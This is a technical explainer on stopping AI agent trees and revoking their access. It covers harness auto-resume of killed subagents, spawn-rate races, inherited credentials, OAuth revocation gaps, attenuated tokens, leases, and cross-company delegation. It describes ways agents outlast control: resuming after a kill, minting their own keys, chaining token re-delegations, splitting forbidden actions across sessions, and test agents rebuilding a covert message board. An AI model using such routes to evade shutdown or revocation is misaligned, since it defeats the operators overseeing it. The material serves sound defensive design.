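Force-quitting the OpenClaw gateway after a polite stop fails may not stop its subagents for good. When the gateway restarts, OpenClaw automatically resumes recently interrupted subagents from their saved conversations, without a new prompt, even if a hard kill left no time to record a shutdown. This is useful after a power failure, but if Maria killed the gateway because B was misbehaving, B may pick up where it left off when she starts the gateway again. She would also need to cancel B's task so that OpenClaw had nothing to resume. To avoid endless restarts, OpenClaw marks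 a subagent that needs recovery repeatedly within a short time and stops resuming it.

Forcibly killing a process is the operating system's most dependable way to stop it, but one of the least permanent ways to stop an agent run by a harness, because the harness treats the sudden end as a crash and resumes the work. The harness can tell a deliberate stop from a crash only if something outside the dead process records that a person ordered the stop, and if the harness checks that record before it resumes anything.

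In Cloudflare's framework, an aborted subagent restarts on its parent's next call, and a schedule may also restart it. Subagents can schedule functions to run later. The framework records which subagent owns each function, and at the scheduled time it wakes the top-level agent and routes the work to that subagent. An abort keeps the subagent's stored data, so a function scheduled before the abort could presumably restart it. Deleting the subagent and its data is safer for a permanent stop. Developers can also add a check that rejects outside requests before they wake a subagent.

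Even if every stopped agent stays stopped, new agents can take over the same activity. *Airlock* reports that before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's test agents turned a shared software repository into a message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. The experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, but within two days newly started agents had built another board, which about 1,200 agents used. In that case, a stop had to cover future test runs as well as the agents already running.

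### Stopping agents one by one while they spawn

An operator who cannot stop a whole tree with one command has to stop the agents individually, and the others may keep spawning in the meantime. A simple calculation shows when the operator can keep up. Let N be the number of live agents, a the rate at which each one spawns others, and m the number that the operator can stop per second. In a short time dt, the agents start aN·dt new ones and the operator stops m·dt, so

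dN/dt = aN − m.

Spawning and stopping balance when aN = m, or N = m/a. To find what happens away from that point, let x = N − m/a be the distance from it. Then dx/dt = ax, so the distance grows exponentially in whichever direction it started. If the tree begins with N₀ agents, the solution is

N(t) = m/a + (N₀ − m/a)·e^(at).

When N₀ is less than m/a, the number falls to zero at time

T = (1/a) · ln[(m/a) / (m/a − N₀)].

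When N₀ is greater than m/a, the number never reaches zero.

Suppose that each agent starts one new agent every 60 seconds and the operator stops 5 agents a second. Then a = 1/60, m = 5 and the balance point is 300 agents. If 100 agents are running when the operator begins, stopping them all takes 60 · ln(300/200), or about 24 seconds. If 400 are running, the operator never finishes, and after a minute there are about 570.

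Now suppose that the operator first blocks new spawns. The term aN disappears, and the time is simply N₀/m.

| Live agents at the start | Time while they keep spawning | Time with spawning blocked first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 290 | 204 seconds | 58 seconds |
| 300 | Never | 60 seconds |
| 400 | Never | 80 seconds |

Blocking saves only four seconds for a tree of 100 agents, so a test on a small tree could make it seem unimportant. It saves much more time close to the balance point, and above that point the operator cannot finish without it. If setting up the block takes 10 seconds and the operator stops no agents in that time, 400 agents grow to about 473, and the whole job takes about 105 seconds instead of 80.

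Unlike the agents in the model, real agents spawn at irregular intervals, so chance could decide the outcome near the balance point. Many agents also never spawn anything, which makes the operator's task easier. But the model assumes that the operator can see every agent and that each stop works immediately. *Airlock* reports that in its main tests on three connected sites, 99 percent of control commands to the busiest site took 2.3 seconds or less. An operator who needed 2.3 seconds for every stop, and waited for each one before sending the next, could stop about 0.43 agents a second, and the balance point would be only 26 agents.

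A single command that ends a whole group avoids this race, which is one reason killing a container is better than killing its processes one at a time. Inside a harness, the nearest equivalent is to refuse all new spawns and then cancel the existing agents. OpenClaw already has a version of the first step, but its purpose is to keep a backlog from overwhelming the gateway. It blocks new subagents when 50 finished results are stuck waiting for delivery.

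If agents can still spawn new ones, the order in which the operator stops them matters. If the operator works from the bottom of the tree up, parents can replace the children they lose. Working from the top down prevents this, but the operator may lose track of the remaining agents if the harness can reach them only through their parents. With spawning blocked and a separate record of every agent, either order works.

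### Depth limits and spawn quotas

Developers can also limit the size of a tree before anyone needs to stop it. A depth limit caps the number of generations, but the number of agents also depends on how many children each one may have. OpenClaw's earlier documentation gives a default depth of one, so subagents could not spawn others. The newer documentation gives a default depth of five, with up to five active children for each agent. With that limit on children, a depth of one allows 5 subagents below the main agent, while a depth of five allows 3,905 (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125).

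OpenClaw runs at most eight subagents at a time by default, so most of a tree that large would be waiting. This limit reduces the cost and the rate of spawning, but a stop order still has to cover the waiting agents. Codex allows one layer of children and six open threads by default, so an operator has far fewer agents to stop.

A limit on the number of live agents, including waiting ones, helps an operator more if it is below the balance point. In the invented example, an operator could always stop every agent under a cap of 200, taking about 66 seconds from a full tree. The operator could not always finish under a cap of 400, because 400 agents try to spawn 6.7 others a second and the operator can stop only 5 a second. Whoever sets the cap therefore needs to know how fast the agents spawn others and how fast someone can stop them.

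A quota on the total number of spawns gives a firmer guarantee. If 400 agents can start no more than 1,000 others between them, an operator has at most 1,400 to stop, which takes no more than 280 seconds at 5 a second. But a long, legitimate job may use up its quota. Claude Code, for example, limits how many subagents run at once but not how many run over a session. This suits long jobs but leaves an operator without this upper bound.

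The quota should also apply to a whole branch of the tree, because with a limit of only five children per parent, each generation can still be five times as large as the last. The runtime that *Airlock* uses sets time limits and quotas on whole branches, and a program on each machine ends tasks that exceed them. An agent therefore can't get a larger allowance by dividing its work among many descendants.

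Such limits also depend on accurate counting. In OpenClaw, a subagent with no recorded end stops counting as active after two hours, or after its own time limit plus a short grace period if that is longer. This clears records of agents that crashed without being marked as finished. But a subagent that had no time limit and was still working after three hours would also drop off the list of active subagents and stop counting towards its parent's limit. The parent could then start another.

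## Credentials that child agents inherit

If Maria can't stop B's process, perhaps because a tool ignores the cancellation, she can still try to make B harmless by revoking the credentials it uses, since B doesn't control the services that accept them. Whether this works depends on how B got its access. If B uses A's key, revoking that key may shut both agents out of a service. But if B has used A's authority to create its own key, revoking A's key may not affect B.

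### Four ways for B to act with A's authority

In the simplest arrangement, A and B share a key. The harness holds the key and attaches it to both agents' requests, so the service can't tell A from B. Revoking the key stops both. Maria can't have the service block B alone, but the harness could stop attaching the key to B's requests.

B may instead have a copy of the key, for example because A included it in the task message. Most keys and tokens are bearer credentials, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. If the issuer revokes the key, every copy stops working. Deleting the key from A's computer has no effect on B's copy, and perhaps nobody knows how many other copies exist. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that secure hardware create a secret key for the agent and that access tokens work only with that key. A copied token would then be useless on another machine,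 but B could still use it if B could ask the same hardware to sign requests.

Third, B may have a token derived from A's, with its own expiry time and perhaps narrower permissions. B may also have used A's access to create a new credential, such as a key for a cloud account that A could administer.

| How B got its access | What revoking A's credential does to B | Can the service tell A from B? |
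|---|---|---|
| Shares a key held by the harness | B loses access | No |
| Has a copy of A's key | B loses access, as does anyone else with a copy | Usually not |
| Has a token derived from A's | Depends on the issuer and on how the service checks tokens | Yes, if the token identifies B |
| Created a new credential | Usually nothing | Yes, but the service may not connect B's credential with A |

If every agent has its own identity, someone can revoke B's access without affecting A. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that one agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once, and describes systems that check a running process and then issue it a short-lived certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends a broker that gives each new agent a unique identity and a token for its task, with no more access than the application may grant. This works only for agents started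 through the broker. B could still start D on a rented server and share its own token with D.

### How OAuth passes access on

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. An authorization server issues tokens, and services such as file storage accept them. Ibrahim and Li note that the Model Context Protocol requires a version of OAuth, so many agents already depend on it. An extension called token exchange lets one party obtain a new token on the strength of an existing one. In Maria's case, it could work like this:

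1. Maria signs in and agrees to let A read and edit her files. The authorization server gives A an access token.
2. A starts B. The harness sends the authorization server A's token, along with a token that identifies B, and asks for read-only access.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether B may act for Maria. A's token can include an entry called `may_act`, which names who may do so.
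4. The server issues B a new token with its own permissions and expiry time.
5. B presents this token to the file service, which checks it and returns the files.

The new token names Maria as the person B acts for. An `act` entry names B as the current actor, and a second one nested inside it can name A as the previous actor. If B obtained a token for D in the same way, D would become the current actor and there would be another nested entry. Under the standard, services are to consider only the current actor when they decide on access and treat earlier actors as information, so a service that follows it would not refuse B just because A had misbehaved. The server can also leave out the `act` entry, which makes B's requests look as if they came from Maria.

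A record of the chain does not by itself limit what each agent in it can do. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that token exchange does not define how permissions should narrow at each step. An authorization server can apply its own rule for narrowing permissions, but the standard does not require one. Ibrahim and Li note that a token's contents can't change after the server issues it, so the token can't reflect later changes in circumstances.

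### How OAuth takes access away

Revocation also takes several steps, and B may keep its access if any of them is missing:

1. Maria removes A's access on her account page, or the harness sends A's token to the server's revocation address.
2. The server marks the token as invalid. If it was a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens, a server that can revoke access tokens should also revoke those from the same grant.
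3. The server looks for tokens derived from A's and revokes them too, if its developers built it to do so.
4. Each service finds out that the tokens are invalid.

The third step is optional because the standard treats an exchange as a single event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. To revoke B's token along with A's, the server has to record where B's token came from. This cascade can also revoke too much if another parent has independently authorised B. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revocation across organisations, requires B to stay active in that case.

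The fourth step can take anywhere from an instant to the remaining life of the token. Suppose that B's token expires at 12:15 and the authorization server revokes it at 12:03. A service that checks the token with that server on every request will reject B's next one. Another service might save time by reusing each result for five minutes. If it last checked at 12:02, B can keep using the service until 12:07. A third service might check tokens offline, verifying the signature with the server's public key and reading the expiry time, so it would accept B's token until 12:15.

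*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites a February 2026 draft standard for global token revocation, which would make it possible to tell a server to revoke all of a user's tokens with a single request. Maria would no longer have to find each token, but services that check tokens offline would still accept them until they expired.

In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026), an engineer at the identity company Okta, compares tokens to the copies of memory data that each core of a processor keeps. These copies become outdated when another core changes the original. A token is a copy of a permission as it stood when the token was issued, so it can become outdated too. Parakhin simulated how many operations an agent making 100 requests per unit of time could carry out after someone had revoked its permission.

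| Method | What limits the unauthorised operations | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer notifies token holders, with a delay of 5 units | Speed × delay | 500 |
| The system checks the permission on use, with delays | Speed × total delay | 2,400 |
| The token expires after 60 units | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| The token allows 50 uses | Number of uses | 50 |

These results follow almost directly from the speeds and delays that Parakhin chose, so they illustrate the formulas but don't show how real services perform. The useful finding is that a limit on uses holds however fast the agent works, because after 50 operations the agent has to ask the issuer for a new token, and the issuer refuses. But the limit applies to each credential separately, so 100 agents with 50 uses each could carry out 5,000 operations. A limit on uses also needs an expiry time, because if B used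 its token once a week, 50 uses would last almost a year.

### Credentials that can only get weaker

Some credentials let their holder create a weaker version but never a stronger one. Security researchers call this attenuation. A well-known example is the macaroon, which Google researchers introduced in 2014. It uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work out the key from the code.

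Suppose that a file service has a secret key K and issues A a macaroon with the identifier id. The macaroon's signature is

s₀ = HMAC(K, id).

A wants B to have read-only access. It adds the condition c₁, "read only", and uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁).

A gives B the identifier, the condition and s₁, but not s₀. To give D access to just one folder, B adds the condition c₂ and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). When D presents its macaroon, the service starts from K, recomputes each signature in turn and checks every condition. B can't remove "read only", because a macaroon without that condition needs s₀, which B can't calculate from s₁.

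A and B can do all this quickly because they don't have to contact the service, but the service can't detect the new macaroons until someone uses them. The service can disable the whole family by refusing id, which all the macaroons share. Blocking B's macaroon without A's is harder unless A added a condition that distinguishes B's. Biscuits, a later design, address this by giving each added block its own revocation identifier. A service that refuses B's block then also refuses everything derived from it, while A's token keeps working. But every service still has to receive the list of revoked identifiers. Parakhin quotes the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, as calling revocation across chains of this kind "largely unsolved".

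Attenuation also doesn't prevent A from giving B its original, unrestricted macaroon. Even a token that allows only one action is powerful if that action is creating an administrator's key. *Agent Authenticator* requires a child's permissions to be a subset of its parent's in three respects: the services it may use, the actions it may take and the expiry time.

Muruaga's system narrows a child's permissions at a gateway between the agents and their tools, so the narrowing doesn't depend on the parent's choices. When an agent delegates to a child, the gateway gives the child only the resources, types of action and classes of data that both the parent's permissions and the child's role allow. Prohibitions on combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an email outside the company, accumulate down the chain. The child also inherits the amount of risk budget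 its parent has already used. Muruaga proves by induction that no agent can reach more resources than its parent could. The theorem allows a child to reach as many as its parent, so access doesn't necessarily shrink along a long chain.

In 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, the gateway gave the expected answer every time, allowing 23 and refusing 76. In 99 percent of measurements, a check took no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle computer, excluding time spent on the model and the network. Muruaga also simulated a fully compromised model by inserting an attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one. Without the gateway, data-theft attacks succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the domain, and none succeeded with it. In separate runs of ordinary work, the share of user tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated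 human approval for sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those actions outright.

The benchmarks were synthetic, and Muruaga designed the more adaptive attacks himself. One of those attacks succeeded by splitting a prohibited combination across two sessions, because the gateway's record covers only one session. An agent that could open a new session would therefore start with a clean record. The tests show that a gateway can limit what a compromised child does, but they did not measure how quickly someone could revoke access for a whole tree of agents.

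### Why 15-minute tokens may last for hours

Short lifetimes seem to solve the problem of missed revocations, since every token soon expires. Suppose that tokens last 15 minutes, a child's token cannot outlast its parent's, and nobody revokes anything. The server issues A's token at 12:00. If B gets a token at 12:05 and uses it to obtain one for D at 12:14, both expire at 12:15, so D has access for only a minute. All the agents' tokens expire by 12:15, however many agents there are.

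Now suppose that every new token lasts for a full 15 minutes. Just before 12:15, A obtains a token for B that lasts until 12:30. Just before 12:30, B obtains one for D that lasts until 12:45, and just before 12:45, D obtains one for a child of its own that lasts until 13:00. Three re-delegations have added 45 minutes. After n of them, the last token expires at about

12:15 + 15n minutes,

so the chain has no end, even though no token lasts more than 15 minutes. A single agent can do the same if the server lets it keep renewing its own token.

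This is also why the timing of a revocation matters. If Maria revokes A's token at 12:10, A can't obtain one for B and the chain never starts. By 12:20, A's token has expired, so revoking it has no effect and she has to find B's. The server could allow no more than three re-delegations, which would end this chain at 13:00, but only if it also counted renewals.

Neither rule helps if one child creates a permanent key. If B creates one at 12:05, it will keep working until somebody deletes it, even if every 15-minute token expires on schedule. A server can prevent this by denying agents the right to create credentials, or by giving any credential they create the same expiry time as the token used to create it.

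### Leases, and what happens when the issuer is down

If no child agent's token may outlast its parent's, a long job needs regular renewals from the top of the tree. The tokens then work like leases, so access ends unless someone renews it. To cut off the tree, the issuer only has to refuse the next renewal. It doesn't have to send the agents a message or rely on their cooperation.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes making a child agent's credentials depend on regular proofs, called heartbeats, that its parent is still running. If the heartbeats stop, the parent's descendants lose their authority within a fixed time. This is meant to stop "zombie agents", which keep acting after an operator has shut down the agent that delegated to them. If Maria ended A abruptly, B would lose its access even though A had no chance to pass on a stop order.

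*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) notes that the time limit depends on assumptions about timing and keys. If B had a copy of A's signing key, for example, B could presumably produce A's heartbeats. If A were malicious, it could also keep sending them, so someone would have to stop A first. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, praises Deochake's approach but says that revocation cascades remain largely unaddressed.

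Short leases make revocation faster but leave agents more dependent on the issuer. Suppose 1,000 agents each renew their lease halfway through its term, and then the issuer goes down.

| | 15-minute leases | 1-minute leases |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time that a revoked agent keeps its access | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| Renewals in normal operation | About 2 a second | About 33 a second |
| First agents lose access after an outage of | 7.5 minutes | 30 seconds |
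| All agents have lost access after an outage of | 15 minutes | 1 minute |

A two-minute outage at the credential issuer would interrupt every agent with a 1-minute lease but none with a 15-minute lease. Services could accept expired leases until the issuer recovered, but then anyone who could disrupt the issuer could also keep a revoked agent working.

*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes that services consider the condition of the whole chain of agents, because one agent's credentials may stay valid after an attacker has compromised an agent earlier in the chain. If the required information is missing or out of date, services deny the request by default. The paper gives worked examples of this rule but doesn't measure how often it would block legitimate work. Muruaga's gateway likewise refuses every action when it can't reach the store where it records evidence, so if the store failed,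 all the agents that depend on the gateway would halt. Notifying every agent directly has a similar weakness. Parakhin points out that if the issuer waits for each holder to confirm a revocation, one offline agent can either hold up the process or force the issuer to proceed without its confirmation.

### Access that outlasts its purpose

An agent may also keep valid access after the reason for it has passed. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) analysed eight production agents and confirmed on three systems that permissions a user had properly granted could remain exploitable after circumstances changed. Matching each permission more precisely to an action reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests revoking access when a task finishes, a workflow is cancelled, or an agent's prompt or model changes. Revoking access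 only after evidence of misuse would leave these outdated permissions active until then.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests the effect of withdrawing access as soon as one part of a task is over. Its system, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent's model and its tools. In one example, the agent has to change a timeout setting and temporarily needs access to a second file. PORTICO gives it a handle, a reference that works only for that file and purpose, and withdraws the handle when the relevant tests pass. The model can't extend its access by claiming that it needs more time, because PORTICO responds only to trusted events.

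Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both systems completed all ten runs of the main comparison. When the agent later tried to reuse its old access, PORTICO refused in all ten runs and the other system allowed it in all ten. The same happened in six further cases in which a script tried to write through an old handle. PORTICO's design all but guarantees these results. They show that the software works as specified but not how often agents misuse old permissions.

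Withdrawing access can also keep agents from finishing their tasks. In a larger set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. In supplementary tests, they completed 31 of 42 with PORTICO and all 42 when access lasted for the whole task. PORTICO sometimes withdrew access too early, and sometimes the agent didn't ask for it again.

Santos-Grueiro also notes that withdrawing access does not erase the model's memory. If B has read a confidential file, the file's contents may remain in B's conversation after the file service has locked B out. PORTICO can't control a shell or network connection that bypasses it. If PORTICO has already approved an operation when the access ends, the operation may still go ahead unless the system checks again immediately before carrying it out.

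### When losing access amounts to termination

None of these mechanisms ends a process. Revocation only limits what B can do at services that check its credentials, so B can still read public web pages and start other local programs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) warns that a delegated agent can keep working after its parent has changed plans, and that saved results can remain after access to their source is lost. Work that an agent has already queued elsewhere may also go ahead.

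Revoking a credential amounts to termination only if the agent can't take another step without it and can't get a replacement. Suppose agent B calls a hosted model with agent A's key and has no other key or model. Once the provider stops accepting that key, B is effectively stopped unless someone restores its access, though a command already under way may still finish. A harness can create the same dependence by checking an agent's own permission before every step. Amazon's L3M system comes close to this when it deletes a retired agent's grant.

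Maria should first take away both agents' ability to obtain credentials, then delete any keys they have created and revoke the remaining tokens. If she revokes A's current token while B can still create keys, B may create a new key before she finishes. An operator should block new spawns before stopping agents one by one for the same reason. If some services check 15-minute tokens offline, Maria also has to wait until the last token expires, 15 minutes after the server issued it.

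Revoking A's key would not stop D, because D has its own model. If A's payment card pays for D's server, cancelling the card might eventually lead the hosting company to turn the server off. But the company may have already taken payment for the month, in which case D could keep running until the month ends.

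## Work passed on to agents that other organisations run

Maria can cancel the subtask that A sent to C and withdraw any credentials that A gave it. But C runs on another company's systems with that company's credentials, so only its operator can end it or list the agents it has started. C may also be working for other people, and ending it would interrupt their work too.

### What crosses the boundary in a hand-off

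When A hands work to C through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), the exchange usually has four steps:

1. A downloads C's agent card, a file that describes what C can do, where to send requests and how to log in.
2. A sends a message describing the subtask.
3. The other company's server creates a task, gives it an identifier and reports its status as the work proceeds.
4. The server returns the results.

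| | What A gets | What stays with the other company |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An identifier, a status, messages and results | The processes that do the work |
| Identity | C's agent card, perhaps with a signature | Which instance is doing the work, and on which model |
| Authority | Requests for more access, if C needs it | Control of C's own credentials |
| Descendants | Nothing, unless C reports them | Any list of the agents that C has started |

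The card can name the company behind C, so Maria at least knows whom to contact. If the card is signed, A can confirm that it came from the web domain it claims. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, notes that confirming who published an agent is separate from deciding whether to trust that publisher.

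If C needs access that it doesn't have, it can pause its task with a status that means "authorisation required". A can then pause its own task and pass the request up the tree until it reaches Maria. AGNTCY points out that A2A does not define what her approval covers, how long it lasts or how she can revoke it. Maria receives no request if C already has the access it needs.

An agent does not have to tell the agent above it which other agents it has started. A message can list the identifiers of other tasks it refers to, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, but a task has no standard field for the agents that C has started. Each further hand-off also creates new identifiers. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, documents a chain in which one agent broker passes a client's task to another. The first broker records which of its tasks corresponds to which of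 the second broker's, and the client never sees the second broker's internal identifiers. If C passed part of the subtask to an agent E at a third company in this way, Maria would need C's operator to find E's task for her.

Maria can send a cancel request through A, but A may not have the task's identifier while C is working. By default under the protocol, A's original request does not return until the task finishes or pauses. As Ghumare explains, version 1.0 added a command that lists a client's own tasks, which A could use to find the identifier. The server may also answer a simple request with a message instead of creating a task, in which case there is nothing to cancel.

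Maria should cancel the task before she revokes A's access to the other company's server. A2A requires the server to check a caller's access before it cancels a task. Some deployments of Agno, an agent framework, require the caller to hold a permission called `agents:run` (*Cancel Agent Task*, Agno documentation). If Maria revoked A's token for the server first, A could no longer cancel the task.

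Maria might be unable to tell from the error message whether the task is over or A has lost access to it. Ghumare advises developers to make a task that doesn't exist look the same as one the caller isn't allowed to see, so that strangers can't discover other people's tasks. A2A also lets a server report "not found" for a task that it has already cancelled and deleted.

### When the tree becomes a graph

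Suppose that Maria's colleague Tomas has an agent, P, that also uses C. Either of them may let C search their company's archive, and C has passed some of the searching to E. Leaving B and D aside, there are now two routes to C:

Maria → A → C → E

Tomas → P → C → E

C now has two parents, so the agents no longer form a tree. In a tree, cutting the link above an agent separates it and all its descendants from the root. Here, cutting the link between A and C still leaves C connected to Tomas. The agents below A overlap with those below P, so Maria can't end everything on her side without affecting Tomas.

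*VERA*, the August 2026 proposal for revocation across organisations, gives an exact rule for who should lose authority in such a graph. Let G be the graph of agents and delegations, where each arrow means that one party has authorised another. The roots are the parties that everyone has agreed to trust as sources of authority, here Maria and Tomas. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken route leads to it from a root. Let reach(G) be the set of all agents with such a route, and let G − e be the graph without delegation e. If someone withdraws e, the agents that should lose authority are

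T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G − e),

where the minus sign between the two sets means "in the first but not the second". These are the agents that had a route before the withdrawal and have none after it.

An agent should lose its authority exactly when every route to it uses e, because any route that avoids e preserves that authority. A computer can find these agents by tracing all the routes twice, once with e and once without, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of agents and delegations.

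### One cascade that revokes too much and one that misses an agent

In *VERA*'s first example, adapted here to Maria and Tomas, A withdraws its delegation to C. Before the withdrawal, A, P, C and E have authority. C and E still have a route through P afterwards, so all four agents should keep their authority.

A simple cascade instead revokes the agent at the end of the withdrawn delegation and everything below it, here C and E. Both lose their access to the archive although Tomas still wants them to have it. *VERA* calls this over-revocation. A simple cascade revokes exactly the right agents on a tree, where each agent has only one route, but it can fail when two agents share a helper.

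The calculation has to treat each permission separately. Suppose A had also given C access to Maria's private files. Tomas could not have authorised that, so C's access to them would depend on A alone. C would then lose access to the files but keep its access to the archive.

The second example has no shared agents. Suppose that B, and not A, had passed the subtask to C, which has no other clients:

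Maria → A → B → C

Maria's company runs A and B, and another company runs C. When A withdraws its delegation to B, both B and C should lose their authority. But if the cascade covers only agents in the records of Maria's company, it revokes B's authority and misses C's, which is under-revocation. This can easily happen by accident because each organisation normally runs its own system for granting and revoking access. OAuth authorization servers, for example, revoke only tokens that they issued themselves.

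### Why simultaneous withdrawals cannot be added together

Return to the first graph, and suppose that A and P both withdraw their delegations to C at five o'clock on Friday. If two servers each handle one withdrawal, neither finds anyone to revoke:

- T(A → C) is empty, because C still has its route through P.
- T(P → C) is empty, because C still has its route through A.

Adding two empty sets gives an empty set, so C and E keep their access. Yet both routes to C have gone. The correct calculation removes both delegations first. Writing R for the set of withdrawn delegations,

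T(R) = reach(G) − reach(G − R) = {C, E}.

Each server relied on a route that the other was about to remove. Handling the withdrawals in sequence works if the second calculation starts from the result of the first. Once the delegation from A is gone, withdrawing the delegation from P removes authority from C and E. But if two organisations keep separate copies of the graph, both may start from the old version. Combining their separate results can miss agents that should lose authority, but it never revokes too many, because an agent left with no route after one delegation is removed still has none after others are removed too.

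*VERA* tested 39,991 sets of two to four simultaneous withdrawals in 200 randomly generated graphs of 80 agents. Adding together the separate answers for each withdrawal missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of the sets, and as many as five in the worst case. The researchers chose withdrawals that led to agents with several parents, where the error occurs, so this figure does not estimate how often it would happen in practice.

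### Tests on agent workflows

The main test used workflows in LangGraph, one of the agent frameworks in Khan's cancellation tests. The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which gave 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had several parents, and in 8, organisations shared agents. The repeats tested whether the software behaved consistently, so the 500 traces cover only 25 separate cases.

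The researchers then withdrew 1,960 delegations from these traces, one at a time, and compared the rules. The simple cascade revoked exactly the right agents 35.7 percent of the time. In the 320 cases where a shared agent still had another parent, it wrongly revoked that agent every time. A cascade within one organisation revoked exactly the right agents 49 percent of the time, but it revoked too few in all 880 cases where an agent at another organisation should have lost authority. *VERA*'s own rule was right every time because the researchers used the same rule to define the right answer.

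Tests of tampering are more informative, because companies may not trust each other's answers. Under *VERA*, the parent's company signs each delegation, and the child's company signs a list of all the delegations the child has accepted. After a delegation is withdrawn, other companies receive a list of the agents that should lose authority and, for every other agent, a signed route that is still valid. If the sender leaves out a surviving route to a revoked agent, the acceptance lists expose the omission. In the LangGraph tests, the software rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers and all 260 attempts to hide a surviving delegation. For a graph of 2,000 agents, each revocation required about 2 milliseconds of calculation and just under half a second of signature checking.

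These results show that the failures can occur in ordinary agent software, but not how common they are. The researchers designed the workflows and labelled which organisation ran each agent. In randomly generated graphs, the error rate depends heavily on how much sharing the generator adds. Their best evidence about real software is a set of 47 graphs extracted from the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. In 31 of the graphs, a component had several parents. But 29 contained loops, which *VERA*'s rule can't handle unless they are first split into successive runs. A graph in source code also doesn't show which delegations happen when the program runs.

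*VERA* also leaves out how a revocation reaches the affected agents and services. An organisation could calculate the revocation correctly in two milliseconds but not send it until an hour later. The paper suggests planning for the number of actions an agent can take before the revocation takes effect, which is its actions per second multiplied by the sum of the token's lifetime and the delivery delay. At 10 actions a second, with a 60-second token and a 5-second delay, C could take 650 actions after it should have lost its authority.

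The answer is exact only for recorded delegations. If C started an agent without recording the delegation, that agent would not appear in G. The scheme also can't prevent a company from signing contradictory records.

Another limit is that *VERA* assumes one valid route is enough. If a payment needs approval from both Maria and Tomas, withdrawing either approval should stop it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* covers both cases by recording the smallest sets of roots that can authorise something. For the archive, those sets are {Maria} and {Tomas}, so if Maria withdraws, {Tomas} remains and C keeps its access. For the payment, the only set is {Maria, Tomas}, so no set remains if Maria withdraws.

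### The shared agent keeps running

When Maria withdraws, *VERA* leaves C alone, which is right for authority because Tomas still wants C to work for him. But Maria can't stop C, which is still running and was in her tree just before she withdrew. A revocation system that protects other clients better will leave someone in this position more often.

Her tree may still have termination reachability, because an engineer at the other company may have an adequate stop path to C. Maria does not, and giving her one would let her end Tomas's work as well. With many clients, this would make C unreliable. If each of 50 clients independently had a 1 percent chance of stopping C on a given day, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

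1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

A company that runs a shared agent therefore has good reason not to let any single client end it.

C might also keep working on Maria's subtask after she withdraws it, because it still has her instructions in memory and can search the archive for her with the access Tomas gave it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* warns that leaving a shared agent unchanged can launder withdrawn authority in this way. The paper proposes tying each piece of work to the authority behind it. When Maria withdraws, C may continue a piece of work only if Tomas's authority is enough on its own, and the system has to record the switch to his authority in a single step. Otherwise the work has to end.

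Khan and Syed similarly tie an agent's permissions to the route by which it received them. A system could then restrict C when it acts for A without affecting its work for P. Both proposals require every protected action to pass through a checkpoint that can identify whose work it is. That may be hard if C handles a request from Tomas and one from Maria in the same conversation. Neither proposal terminates C or clears what it has read from its memory.

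Even ending C might not be enough if other agents have already used its results. *Airlock* notes that cancelling a single A2A task does not reach agents that have already read a faulty result, while stopping the whole workflow also ends unaffected work.

### What a contract can provide

Since the protocol gives Maria no control over C's process, her company could ask for it in a contract. To be useful in an emergency, the contract would need to settle at least the following before the work starts:

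- who at the other company can end C, and how to reach them at any hour
- what proof they will accept that a request comes from Maria
- how quickly they must act, and what they must then report
- whether C may pass work to other companies, and on what terms

The last item matters because delays can add up along a chain of companies. Suppose that Maria's subtask passes through four companies, each of which promises to stop its own agents within 10 minutes and then notify the next. The last agent could run for another 40 minutes. If each company forwarded the order immediately, before stopping its own agents, the last agent would stop within 10 minutes plus the time spent forwarding. A contract should therefore specify when to pass on a stop order as well as when to comply with it.

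Reliability also falls with each company added to the chain. If each of the four companies independently acts on time in 95 percent of cases, all four do so in about 81 percent (0.95⁴). Maria could ask for a ban on further hand-offs, but this would exclude companies that depend on other organisations' specialist agents.

A contract mainly helps by giving someone at the other company clear permission to end C at Maria's request. It does not create the technical means to do so, and if the company breaks its promise, she may receive compensation only after the harm has happened. The company could strengthen the promise by building an automatic control that ends the right process when it receives a valid request from Maria. But if C also serves Tomas, there may be no separate process to end for Maria.

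### Separate instances for each client

The other company could run a separate instance of C for each client. Maria's instance, C₁, would receive work only from A, and Tomas's instance, C₂, only from P:

Maria → A → C₁

Tomas → P → C₂

Each instance now has one parent, so the simple cascade no longer revokes too much at this point in the graph. More importantly, the company can let Maria end C₁ without giving her any power over Tomas's work. Both instances can still use the same model, because only their processes, memory and credentials have to be separate. Most of the extra work is in keeping many small sets of state apart and starting new instances when clients arrive.

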